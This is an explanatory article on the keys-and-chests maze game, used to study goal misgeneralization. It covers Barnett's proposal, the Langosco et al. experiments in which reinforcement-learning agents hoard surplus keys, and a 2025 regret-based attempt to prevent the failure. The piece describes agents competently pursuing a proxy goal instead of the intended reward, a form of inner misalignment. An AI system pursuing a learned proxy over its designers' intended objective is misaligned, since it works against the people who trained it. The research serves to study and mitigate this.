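# Keys and Chests: A Toy Demonstration of Goal Misgeneralization

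## The game Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019

Keys and chests is a small maze game that AI safety researchers use to study how an agent can learn the wrong goal and then pursue it well. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes a key to open. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in a 2019 online post. He predicted that an agent trained in mazes where keys are scarce would learn to pursue keys, and would keep pursuing them in later mazes with far more keys than it needs.

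### Training and learned goals

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings and takes an action, and some actions bring a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable settings, and training nudges those settings so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. One run through the game is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return. Most training methods use the discounted return, which counts later rewards for slightly less, so a chest opened sooner adds more to it.

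Designers can't train an agent on every situation it will meet, so they train it on a limited range of situations, called the training distribution. An agent is out of distribution when it faces kinds of situations that were absent or rare in training. Reward shapes behavior only in the situations the agent trains on, so two policies can earn the same return in every training maze and still behave differently in a new one.

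In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worried about a version of this in which a trained model might itself search for actions that serve some internal objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer and asked when training would produce one and how its objective would differ from the one used to score it during training.

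Evan Hubinger later split the worry into two problems on the podcast AXRP (2021). Outer alignment means making the loss function (the score that training is meant to lower, and the counterpart of reward) match what people want. Inner alignment means making the objective that the model learns match the loss function. Barnett's game is about inner alignment. The designer wants open chests and rewards the agent for opening them, so the reward is correct, and if the agent ends up pursuing something else, the fault lies in what it learned. This mismatch between the training objective and the learned one is usually called inner misalignment, though authors disagree on whether the model has to be a mesa-optimizer for the term to apply.

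### Hubinger's call for a demonstration

Barnett proposed the game in response to a request from Hubinger. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a list of possible studies, Hubinger had suggested looking for a model that competently pursues a proxy out of distribution while doing badly on the true reward. A few days before Barnett's post, Hubinger singled out a clear demonstration of this kind as the experiment most worth doing.

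Hubinger's own illustration was also a maze. Suppose an agent trains on small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end, and then faces a larger maze in which the arrow is somewhere else. The agent might be unable to navigate the larger maze at all. This is a capability failure, because the agent no longer acts competently toward any goal. It might instead go to the end, as intended, or it might skillfully find its way to the arrow. Researchers now call this last outcome goal misgeneralization: the agent stays competent out of distribution but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Reaching the end is the intended objective (what training rewards), and reaching the arrow is a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behavior in training but not elsewhere. An agent's behavioral objective is the goal its behavior appears to pursue, whatever happens inside the agent.

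Hubinger thought such an experiment could disappoint in two ways. If the designer deliberately made two goals identical in training, it shouldn't be very surprising when the agent picked the wrong one. And if the environment offered too many proxies, a tester couldn't tell which one the agent had learned. So he thought the ideal environment would be fairly natural, with a few known proxies that could be tested separately.

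### The rules, and why scarcity matters

The agent moves around a grid with walls. It automatically picks up a key when it steps onto the key's tile, and it can carry any number of keys. If it steps onto a chest's tile while carrying a key, it opens the chest, which uses up both the chest and the key. Any key opens any chest, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. If it has no key, it can walk across the chest's tile and nothing happens.

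A chest opens whenever the agent crosses it while carrying a key, even if the agent was on its way to something else, so opening a chest is not a separate action.

Now take a maze with k keys and c chests. Every opening consumes one of each, so the agent can open at most min(k, c) chests, whichever number is smaller. Add one key and the limit becomes min(k + 1, c). That is one more chest if k is below c, and no change otherwise. Here are two mazes with the numbers reversed, at one unit of reward per chest:

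| Maze | Highest possible return | Gain from one more key | Gain from one more chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 6 chests | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The highest possible return before discounting is the same in both settings, but keys are scarce in one and chests in the other. With 3 keys and 6 chests, each key is worth one unit of reward if the agent has time to reach a chest with it, and at least three chests must stay shut. With 6 keys and 3 chests, three keys are enough to open every chest, so any steps the agent spends fetching more are wasted.

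Barnett proposed training the agent on keys-scarce levels, mazes with fewer keys than chests, and then testing it on keys-plentiful levels, mazes with more keys than chests. Collecting every key is an excellent strategy on a keys-scarce level. The number of chests opened always equals the number of keys collected minus the number still in hand, so as long as the agent rarely carries more than a key or two, counting keys gives nearly the same score as counting chests. The agent also doesn't need to look for chests, because there are so many that it will nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. Barnett also suggested keeping training episodes short enough that the agent almost never runs out of keys to collect. It would then get hardly any practice at levels where only chests are left, the one situation in which a pure key collector has nothing to do.

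An agent that also steered toward chests would probably do a little better in training, since it would collect its rewards sooner. The size of this advantage depends on the layout, and if it is small, training only weakly discourages the simpler habit.

This partly answers Hubinger's worry about triviality. Keys are useful because of how the game works, and nobody declares them equivalent to chests. The designer only adjusts the ratio of keys to chests, but does so to make the proxy succeed, which a skeptic could fairly call contrived. Hubinger had also guessed that the easiest proxies to demonstrate in the systems of the time would be those that bring about the true goal as a side effect when pursued, as when a robot leaves a room clean because it aims to sweep often. He guessed that it would be harder to produce proxies that the agent can increase only by first working out how to achieve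 the true goal, such as the amount of dirt in the robot's dustpan. Key collecting looks like the first kind of proxy.

### What Barnett predicted, and how to check it

Barnett expected that on a level with plentiful keys, the agent would spend its time collecting keys and open few chests or none. "Few" is the safer prediction, because an agent carrying keys opens every chest it crosses and would earn nothing only if its route between keys missed every chest. The weaker claim, that the agent gathers keys it cannot use, is more relevant to the agent that Langosco and colleagues later trained.

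One of the two tests Barnett proposed was to put the agent in a maze much larger than any it had trained on, with many keys. If it navigated well and picked up many keys but opened hardly any chests, a capability failure could not explain the result, because finding keys in a large, unfamiliar maze takes skill. If it got lost and found few keys or chests, nothing could be concluded about its goal.

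The other test was to compare the trained agent with two hand-coded agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. Barnett thought that if the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, observers could be confident that it had learned the proxy goal.

Because pickup is automatic, even a perfect chest opener will sometimes walk over a key it does not need, so a few surplus keys in an agent's inventory do not by themselves show that it is pursuing keys. The hand-written chest opener shows how many surplus keys are accidental. The trained agent has to be compared with the two hand-written agents on keys-plentiful levels, since those two would follow much the same routes on keys-scarce levels. A trained agent could also fall between the two, hoarding keys and still opening most of the chests, and Barnett offered only a qualitative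 standard of similarity for judging it.

Barnett compared the game to human evolution. Humans evolved where calories were scarce, so an appetite for calories helped them reproduce. Calories are now easy to get in much of the world, but the appetite remains and sometimes harms people's ability to reproduce. Evolution corresponds to training, reproduction to opening chests, and calories to keys.

One reader pointed out that the reverse happens too. Sunlight and in-person company were once abundant and are now scarcer, and many people miss them without making much effort to get them. This fits the game fairly well, because chests were everywhere in training and are rare in the test, and the agent may never have learned to seek them out. The parallel is looser for harm, because too many calories can damage a body, whereas fetching a surplus key only wastes the agent's steps.

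### The comments under the post

The most consequential comment came from Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors on the 2019 paper. Mikulik thought the game was one of the best proposals so far, simple and easy to extend, but doubted that key collecting would be enough to show mesa-optimization, because the agent's policy might be too simple to count. Barnett's comparison with hand-written agents cannot remove this doubt, because it covers only behavior, and an agent can behave like a key collector without doing any internal search.

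Another reader asked why it matters whether the agent uses internal search, arguing that the danger comes from capabilities carrying over to new situations when the objective does not. Mikulik largely agreed, replying that a working demonstration of an inner alignment failure would be exciting enough, and that the caveat was only that such a failure does not necessarily involve a mesa-optimizer.

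Hubinger had argued more strictly in his proposal that a model needs some sort of internal search to have an objective that can fail to carry over. Rohin Shah, who had recently written a similar proposal, disagreed. Shah argued that a model could learn heuristics that do not look like search and still perform capably in new situations, and that an observer could infer a behavioral objective from what the model did.

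Barnett took a similar view in a follow-up post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, using the game as the example. A simple network could take in the board and return whichever move brings the agent closer to the nearest key. Barnett thought such a network hardly deserved to be called an optimizer, since it just applies a heuristic. Finding keys in a maze doesn't require elaborate planning either. In many mazes, an agent would do fairly well by following a wall until it sees a key and then looking a few steps ahead.

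It is still useful to know what goes on inside the agent. In another discussion, Mikulik distinguished a system that looks as if it optimizes for something from one that internally evaluates that thing to make decisions. Only the second description gives much idea of when to expect the pattern to break. If a key is just behind a wall and the route to it starts by leading away from it, an agent that plans routes to keys will take the detour, while one that merely steps toward the nearest key may get stuck. The two agents could be indistinguishable on easier mazes.

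Another commenter expected the failure to be more likely if the agent saw only the 5x5 patch of grid around it. An agent that saw the whole maze could more easily discover the policy of going to the nearest key, then the nearest chest, and so on, which would still work when keys became plentiful. An agent with the smaller view would have to explore, and would learn to take any key it saw and to open any chest it saw while holding a key. That works well in training as long as the layout puts a chest between one key and the next, because the agent will have used its first key before it reaches another. On a level with plentiful keys, the same agent would keep picking up the keys in view and would not look for chests, though the commenter guessed that it would still open one it came across. It would also need a network with some memory to keep track of where it had been.

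The commenter wanted results for both the full view and the small window. The comparison is useful because, with the small window, some hoarding would be sensible even for an agent whose only goal was to open chests. It would not know how many chests remained, and a nearby key takes little effort to pick up and might turn out to be useful. If the same agent could see the whole maze and already held three keys for the three chests in it, it would have no reason to collect more.

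## The agent trained by Langosco and colleagues

Two years after Barnett proposed the game, a team that met through AI Safety Camp, a program that brings people together for safety research projects, built it and trained an agent on it. In their May 2021 preprint, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues described four demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, which they then called objective robustness failure. Keys and chests was the last of the four.

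By the time the work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2022, the team had switched to the present name. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) kept the four experiments and added a formal definition of the failure. The team presented the results as the first explicit demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Hubinger and Shah, who had both wanted to see such experiments, gave the team guidance and feedback.

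### Building the game and training the agent

The team adapted the game from Heist, one of 16 small video games in the Procgen suite. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built Procgen at OpenAI to test whether agents learn skills that carry over to new levels, and described it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An algorithm generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. In the original Heist, the player moves through a maze, picks up colored keys and opens locks of the matching colors to reach a gem. The adapted version has only keys and chests, and it uses Barnett's rules.

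Langosco and colleagues trained the agent only on keys-scarce levels, which had twice as many chests as keys, and tested it on keys-plentiful levels, which had twice as many keys as chests. They report these ratios but not the numbers of keys and chests, which makes one of their results hard to interpret.

The agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that changes the policy a little at a time. PPO trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy, and it alone chooses the agent's actions. The critic estimates how much discounted reward the agent will receive from its current situation onward, and training reinforces actions that turn out better than that estimate.

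Both share an image-processing network modeled on Impala, an earlier reinforcement learning system, but without Impala's memory components. The agent therefore chooses each action from a single image of the game, 64 pixels square. It can't remember picking up a key, so it has to look at the key icons in the top right corner to know how many it holds.

The discount factor was 0.999, so each step of delay takes 0.1% off the value of a reward. By default, the team trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. These defaults presumably apply to keys and chests, since the team lists no separate settings for it. In Procgen experiments, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. By that standard, 100,000 levels should be plenty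 for an agent to learn to navigate unfamiliar mazes.

The agent could probably see the whole maze, because the team used Heist's ordinary "hard" setting rather than the memory variant, which shows only a small area around the player. If so, a limited view wouldn't explain why the agent hoarded keys. It would still have to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left, and training gave it little reason to learn to do that.

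### What it did when keys were plentiful

On the test levels the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although it could use at most half of them. Langosco and colleagues write that the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent across ten training runs that differed only in their random choices.

It is less clear how long the agent left chests unopened. Koch and colleagues wrote in the text that the agent collects all the keys before opening "the last chest", which suggests that it opens most chests along the way and leaves one until the end. In the caption to their pictures of the game, they instead wrote "any remaining chests", which could mean several. Both wordings remain in later versions. Either way, the agent probably opened some chests by accident as it crossed them.

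Barnett had expected an agent that would open few chests or none, but this agent's behavior was less extreme. The team described its behavioral objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". That supports the weaker prediction, that the agent would gather keys it cannot use. Most of the evidence would also fit a slightly different goal, which is to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. The two goals lead to different behavior only after the agent has picked up the last key. An agent with the second goal would then head for the chests, while an agent that mostly cares about keys would have little left to do.

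At that stage, the agent occasionally went after the key icons in its own inventory display and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, with one or more chests still shut. It could never succeed, because the icons are not part of the maze. In training the agent had probably rarely held more than a key or two, so a corner full of key icons would have been unfamiliar.

This is the experiment's most memorable result, and it suggests that keys attracted the agent even when only chests could give it reward. But it is an awkward example of *competent* pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent that spends hundreds of steps trying to reach a picture of a key has misread the screen, and it is no better at collecting keys than at opening chests. These episodes look like a mixture of goal misgeneralization and capability failure.

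### What a detour costs

Collecting surplus keys wastes time, but it need not cost the agent much reward. Take a level with 6 keys and 3 chests, and suppose each chest is worth one unit. A chest that the agent opens at step t adds 0.999^t to the discounted return. An agent that opens chests at steps 10, 20 and 30 gets

0.999^10 + 0.999^20 + 0.999^30 ≈ 0.990 + 0.980 + 0.970 ≈ 2.94.

If the agent first takes a 60-step detour to fetch every key, it opens the same chests at steps 70, 80 and 90 and gets about 2.77. The table also includes a case in which only the last chest opens late and one in which the agent never opens that chest.

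| What the agent does | Steps at which chests open | Return without discounting | Discounted return | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the chests directly | 10, 20, 30 | 3 | 2.94 | none |
| Postpones only the last chest | 10, 20, 90 | 3 | 2.88 | 2% |
| Collects every key first | 70, 80, 90 | 3 | 2.77 | 6% |
| Never opens the last chest | 10, 20 | 2 | 1.97 | 33% |

At this discount rate, delaying every chest by about 405 steps would reduce the agent's total discounted reward as much as leaving one chest in three shut. In training, too, a roundabout route that delayed every chest by 10 steps would reduce that total by only 1%. Training therefore gave the agent little incentive to reach chests quickly, as long as it got to them eventually.

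In the appendix to the revised preprint, Koch and colleagues plotted the agent's average return during training and noted that it was "much lower" on the test levels than on the training levels. The caption doesn't specify whether the return is discounted. It probably isn't, because Cobbe and colleagues plot raw returns in their own Procgen charts and later users tend to do the same. In that case, a detour doesn't lower the return at all, provided that the agent reaches every chest before the episode ends. If the return is discounted, a detour still lowers it by only a few percent in an example like the one above. A large drop therefore needs some other explanation.

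One possibility is that the agent left chests shut. It might have been busy with the icons, or it might have run out of time after a long tour of the keys, or it might simply have got stuck somewhere in the maze. These have different implications, because getting stuck would be an ordinary capability failure. (In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilt the game, the expected harm from pursuing keys is mainly long detours that delay the chests.)

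The other possibility is that the maximum return differs between training and test levels, since the agent can open only min(k, c) chests. Suppose every level had 6 keys, with 12 chests in training and 3 in testing. The ratios would be as described, but the best possible return would fall from 6 to 3, so even an agent that opened as many chests as it could would earn half as much in testing. If the test levels instead had 12 keys and 6 chests, the maximum would stay at 6 and the drop would come from the agent's behavior. The published ratios fit both cases, so we can't tell from the graph how much reward the agent gave up by chasing keys.

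Three counts would have settled most of this: how many surplus keys the agent picked up, what share of the available chests it opened, and how often the icons distracted it. These would not have been hard to collect, and the documentation for *Procgen Benchmark* even includes sample code for recording how many keys the player holds in Heist. The team also didn't run Barnett's comparison with hand-written agents, so there is no measure of how many surplus keys an efficient chest opener would have picked up by accident. "Goes out of its way" is a judgment from watching the agent play rather than a measurement, though it may well be right, and the team released videos.

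Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that other objectives might explain what their agents did. They aimed only to show that a plausible proxy existed, and the observations are more than enough for that.

### Why the agent might have learned to want keys

Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened because collecting keys is a less sparse objective than opening chests. An objective is sparse if the agent rarely achieves it, which leaves the agent little feedback to learn from. They think the agent succeeds more often at collecting keys, and that doing so still correlates with reward on the training levels.

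This is plausible early in training. An agent that wanders at random only has to reach a key to pick it up, but to open a chest it must reach a key and then a chest. Later the difference almost disappears, because a capable agent uses nearly every key it finds on a level where keys are scarce. Picking up a key also gives no reward in itself, so it isn't obvious how the frequency of pickups could influence training.

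The hoarding may arise through the critic. On a keys-scarce level, another key usually means another open chest, so the critic's estimate of future reward should jump when the agent takes one. PPO then reinforces the steps that led to the key, before any chest has opened. On a test level with three chests, a fourth key is useless, but training never required the actor or the critic to learn that exception. This explanation would not require keys to be much more frequent than openings. The team did not test either explanation, and they examined the critic in only one of their games, CoinRun.

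### How the other experiments compare

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the team moved it to random places, the agent generally still went to the end of the level and often missed the coin.

The critic and the actor learned different things. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just before the wall at the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. When the team let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases where it got that far, which suggests that the actor was not trying to reach the wall. So even if the critic in keys and chests did overvalue surplus keys, that alone would not establish the actor's goal.

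The CoinRun experiment also had the kind of control that the keys and chests experiment lacked. The team worked out how often an agent that ignored the coin would still bump into it, and compared their agent with that baseline. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so it was not entirely indifferent to the coin.

The two maze experiments were simpler. In one, the agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In the other, it learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes over 1,000 agents trained on a simplified version of the second maze and traces the preference to the color channel an agent used to detect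 its target. Retraining with a different random seed could change the preference. The ten seeds in the original work are therefore useful, since a single trained agent could have been a fluke.

These experiments differ from keys and chests in how much the agent could learn about the intended goal from its training levels. When the coin is always at the end of the level, going to the coin and going to the end earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell which one the designer meant. In keys and chests, collecting keys is an imperfect stand-in for opening chests. The agent was rewarded for opening a chest but not for picking up a key, so it had the information it needed. The cheese experiment gives some reason to think that this information may not be enough. The team also trained agents with the cheese at random spots within a region around the corner, which made the corner an imperfect guide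 to the cheese, and the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In CoinRun, far less contrary evidence was enough to make a difference. When the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often at test time, and more randomization helped further. The equivalent for keys and chests would be to mix a few keys-plentiful levels into training, where an agent that collected every key would earn slightly less reward than one that went straight for the chests. Langosco and colleagues did not try this. The effect on training might have been weak, because at their discount rate a 60-step detour on such a level reduces the return by only about 6%.

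## The 2025 rebuild and the attempt to prevent the failure

Adding levels with plentiful keys to training is an obvious remedy for hoarding, but designers usually don't know in advance which proxy an agent will learn. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (July 2025), Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested whether training could find the useful levels by itself. They rebuilt keys and chests, along with two mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese, and compared ordinary training with methods that select levels where the agent does much worse than it could.

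### The rebuilt game

The agent is a mouse in a 13x13 grid. A level generator makes each square a wall with 25% probability, then places the mouse, keys and chests at random on the free squares. Keys-scarce levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and keys-plentiful levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Opening a chest earns one unit of reward. The episode ends after 128 steps or when the mouse has opened three chests, the most possible in either kind of level.

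The agent receives the game as five grids of yes-or-no values rather than as an image. The grids show the walls, the mouse, the remaining chests, the remaining keys and the keys the agent holds. The agent can therefore see the whole maze. Its inventory has a separate grid, which should prevent the mistake the 2022 agent made when it chased the icons of keys it already held. The learning method, the type of network and the discount factor are much the same as in 2022. Training lasted 400 million steps, twice as many as in the cheese mazes.

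This setup removes an ambiguity in the 2022 results. The mouse can open at most three chests in both kinds of level, so a lower return on keys-plentiful levels can't be due to a lower maximum. Delay can reduce the return by at most 12%, because a chest opened on the last step is still worth 0.999^127 ≈ 0.88. Any drop beyond that must come from chests the mouse never opened.

To check for hoarding, the team recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried during test episodes. At most three keys are useful on a keys-plentiful level, so a mouse carrying more than three has a surplus. The agents that earned little on these levels tended to carry many keys.

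This measure is cruder than counting surplus pickups. An average below three can miss some hoarding late in an episode, and an agent that was seeking chests but couldn't find them would also carry a full inventory. The team didn't run Barnett's hand-written agents, but it trained some agents only on keys-plentiful levels, which are close to the chest-opening comparison that the 2022 experiment lacked.

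### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so the reward can never discourage pursuing the proxy.

The size of the shortfall is the policy's regret:

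regret = best achievable return on the level − return the policy gets.

In the earlier example with 6 keys and 3 chests, the direct route earned 2.94 and the full tour of the keys earned 2.77, so the tour has a regret of about 0.17. An agent that never opens the last chest has a regret of 0.97.

In keys and chests the two classes are only approximate. Even an efficient chest opener sometimes makes a short detour for a second key, if that speeds up the chests that follow. In some keys-plentiful levels all the keys lie on the best route to the chests, so hoarding them doesn't slow the agent down. In some keys-scarce levels, an agent that fetches keys too eagerly loses a lot of time. The team simply sorted levels by their numbers of keys and chests.

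### Two theorems

Standard training optimizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. According to the first theorem, if distinguishing levels make up a small enough share of that mix, a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy goal after deployment.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that plays the other 99% perfectly and earns nothing on the distinguishing levels falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return. If training can end with any policy within 0.01 of the best, it may end with this one. Now suppose that 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and that the agent falls more than 0.5 short of the best return on each. Its average shortfall is then more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

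The theorem shows only that such a policy is among the acceptable ones. Whether training produces that policy depends on what a neural network learns easily, which the proof does not cover.

The second theorem is about a different training target, called minimax expected regret. The aim is to make the policy's regret as small as possible on whichever mix of levels is worst for it. If a policy comes within some margin ε of this target, it is also within ε of the best possible return on every mix of levels from the game, including the one it meets in deployment. The proof is short. The worst mix is at least as bad for the policy as the deployment mix, so

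regret in deployment ≤ regret on the worst mix ≤ 0 + ε.

The value is zero because the agent sees the whole maze, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has no regret.

The margin is much stricter here than in the first theorem, where an ε of 0.01 allowed complete failure on 1% of the levels. Now the policy must come within 0.01 of the best on every level. The team also proved the converse, that any policy this good on every mix must be close to the minimax target. So the guarantee nearly restates the target, and the practical question is whether training can reach it.

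The guarantee also gets weaker if the agent can't see the whole maze, as with the 5x5 window a commenter suggested for Barnett's game. No policy can then be perfect in every maze, because the agent has to guess where the chests are. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that training can stall in this situation, because it keeps returning to levels where the remaining regret can't be reduced.

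### Choosing levels by regret

Ordinary training, called domain randomization here, draws fresh levels from the fixed mix. The team compared it with two existing methods in which a program called the adversary chooses the levels. In one of them, prioritized level replay, the adversary draws levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096. The agent then trains on the stored levels.

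ACCEL also adds edited copies of the stored levels. Each copy gets 12 small random changes, such as a new wall or a key in a different place. In the main experiments these edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so ACCEL couldn't turn a keys-scarce level into a keys-plentiful one. It could only make edited copies of the keys-plentiful levels that appeared in the mix.

The adversary looks for levels with high regret rather than low scores because some levels are impossible. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low on easy levels, because the agent succeeds, and on unsolvable ones, because even the best policy fails. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary look for low returns instead, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the stored levels in one cheese maze under most training mixes. In keys and chests, agents trained this way performed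 poorly even on keys-scarce levels.

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best achievable return, which the team found exactly by using a program to check every viable sequence of keys and chests. On a keys-plentiful level, there are 720 ways to choose and order three of the ten keys, 6 ways to order the three chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that there is always a key for the next chest. The program calculated the return for all 720 × 6 × 5 = 21,600 sequences.

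The other way was to estimate regret from samples. The adversary subtracted the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return the agent had ever achieved on it, which stood in for the best achievable return. This requires no special knowledge of the game.

### What worked and what didn't

Agents trained the ordinary way misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels had plentiful keys. At 128 steps per maze, 400 million training steps cover about three million mazes. With a 1% share, an agent would therefore have trained on roughly 30,000 mazes with plentiful keys and still hoarded keys. In CoinRun, changing 2% of the levels had been enough to make a large difference.

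Part of the reason may be that detours reduce return only slightly. When a tenth of the levels have plentiful keys, an agent that still opens every chest in time loses at most about 1% of its overall return. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one of the cheese mazes had the same 10% threshold, and a mouse there that goes to the usual corner and stays put gets no reward when the cheese is elsewhere.

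The failure in keys and chests also didn't depend on making the proxy especially conspicuous. In the other cheese maze, where the proxy goal was a dish, the team showed the agent the dish's position in six identical grids. When they used only one grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust. In keys and chests, keys on the floor and chests each had just one grid, although the inventory had another.

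With exact regret, ACCEL prevented the failure at every positive share of keys-plentiful mazes the team tested, down to one in 100,000. At that rate, three million new mazes would include only about 30 of them. The adversary could identify these by their high regret, keep them and fill its store with edited copies.

If the original mix has no keys-plentiful levels, the adversary has none to copy. In a separate experiment, the team used a coin flip during editing to set whether keys or chests would be scarce, and the adversary then found keys-plentiful levels even when the original mix had none. But in that case the designer has already supplied the missing levels through the editing rules.

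ACCEL did worse in this game than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from samples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is because an agent is unlikely to earn a high return by luck where chests are rare. The invented numbers below show how this could mislead the adversary.

| Kind of level | Best achievable return | Best return so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
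|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys scarce | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Keys plentiful | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The agent does far worse on the keys-plentiful level, but it has never done well there, so the estimate is close to zero. The adversary therefore selects the keys-scarce level more often. ACCEL's editing probably worsened the problem by producing more levels of the wrong kind. Plain replay, which can't edit levels, was less affected by the error.

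An agent that consistently hoards keys provides no evidence of how much it could have earned by going to the chests. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the agent pursues the proxy most strongly, which is a serious weakness. The exact calculation avoids this problem, but it is possible only because the maze is small enough to solve by brute force.

The team suggested training a second agent to estimate the best achievable return. The existing method PAIRED does something similar, but *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a bad approximation of regret. It also says that a more direct method, training a new agent to solve each level under consideration, is computationally expensive. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) addresses the same problem,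 partly in a maze with one key and a locked door, where there are no surplus keys to hoard.

### Agents trained only on plentiful keys

Agents trained only on keys-plentiful levels had trouble when keys became scarce, while agents trained on every other mix did well on keys-scarce levels. The team attributes this to keys-scarce levels being out of distribution for agents that had never seen one.

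The team didn't report what these agents did instead of opening chests. They may have gone from one locked chest to another, which would be the reverse of hoarding keys. If keys were always close by in training, an agent could learn to head for chests and never learn to look for keys. That would fit the comparison with sunlight and company under Barnett's post. But the agents may instead have got lost, which would be a capability failure.

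Replacing one kind of training level with the other only shifts the failure to the kind that was removed. Ordinary training on a mix with 10% keys-plentiful levels produced agents that handled both kinds.

### What the remedy requires

Choosing levels by regret is attractive mainly because the designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing. The method still requires that the agent can be trained on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. Keys and chests easily meets both conditions, since opening a chest is always the right thing to reward.

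In other settings, rewards may be least reliable in the rare situations that the adversary seeks out. If the reward is wrong there, the method could reinforce the mistake. The adversary also can't help if the designer can't reach any distinguishing levels before deployment. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

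Regret, the shortfall from the best possible outcome, also doesn't indicate how harmful a failure is. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that it can't separate disappointing results from disastrous ones. They propose comparing the agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. In keys and chests that baseline is zero, because no chest opens on its own. A key hoarder that opens even one chest by accident beats the baseline, however large its regret.

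### Work since the rebuild

No later experiment appears to have used the keys-and-chests setup. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a loose parallel. A language model moved through a grid maze containing a useless key and picked it up in 17% of its runs. This behavior didn't come from training on mazes where keys were scarce, so it is weak evidence about Barnett's prediction.

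The closest follow-up, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), studies how such goals develop during training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, including Farrugia-Roberts, trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The agent first moved up and left indiscriminately. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, collecting the cheese on the way if it could, and only then learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and a measure of the policy's complexity rose.

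The agent went through a corner-seeking stage even though the cheese was somewhere else in most of its training levels. Hoarding keys could be a similar stage, a simple policy that earns most of the reward and that the agent abandons only under enough training pressure. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens in keys and chests.

The order of training may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to find an object of one color and shape, then retrained many of them on a different object. The retrained agents often kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that the new goal didn't share. An agent trained first on keys-scarce levels and only later on keys-plentiful ones might therefore keep collecting surplus keys for longer than one trained on both from the start.

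## What the agent's behavior shows about inner misalignment

In 2021 Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, covered the team's experiments in *We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment*. With that title, Miles makes the strong claim that a failure researchers had predicted in theory had now appeared in trained agents. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about the same agents, and write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

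### The dispute over the term

Both statements can be true, because people use "inner misalignment" in two ways. In the original sense, from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), only a mesa-optimizer can be inner misaligned, and we can't conclude that the agent is one just because it collects surplus keys.

Rohin Shah uses the term "inner alignment failure" more broadly, based on how a model behaves when circumstances change. The term applies if the model acts competently but as though it were optimizing for something people don't want, whatever computation produces the behavior. Hoarding keys fits this usage fairly well, although Shah has in mind catastrophic failures, and a wasted detour isn't catastrophic.

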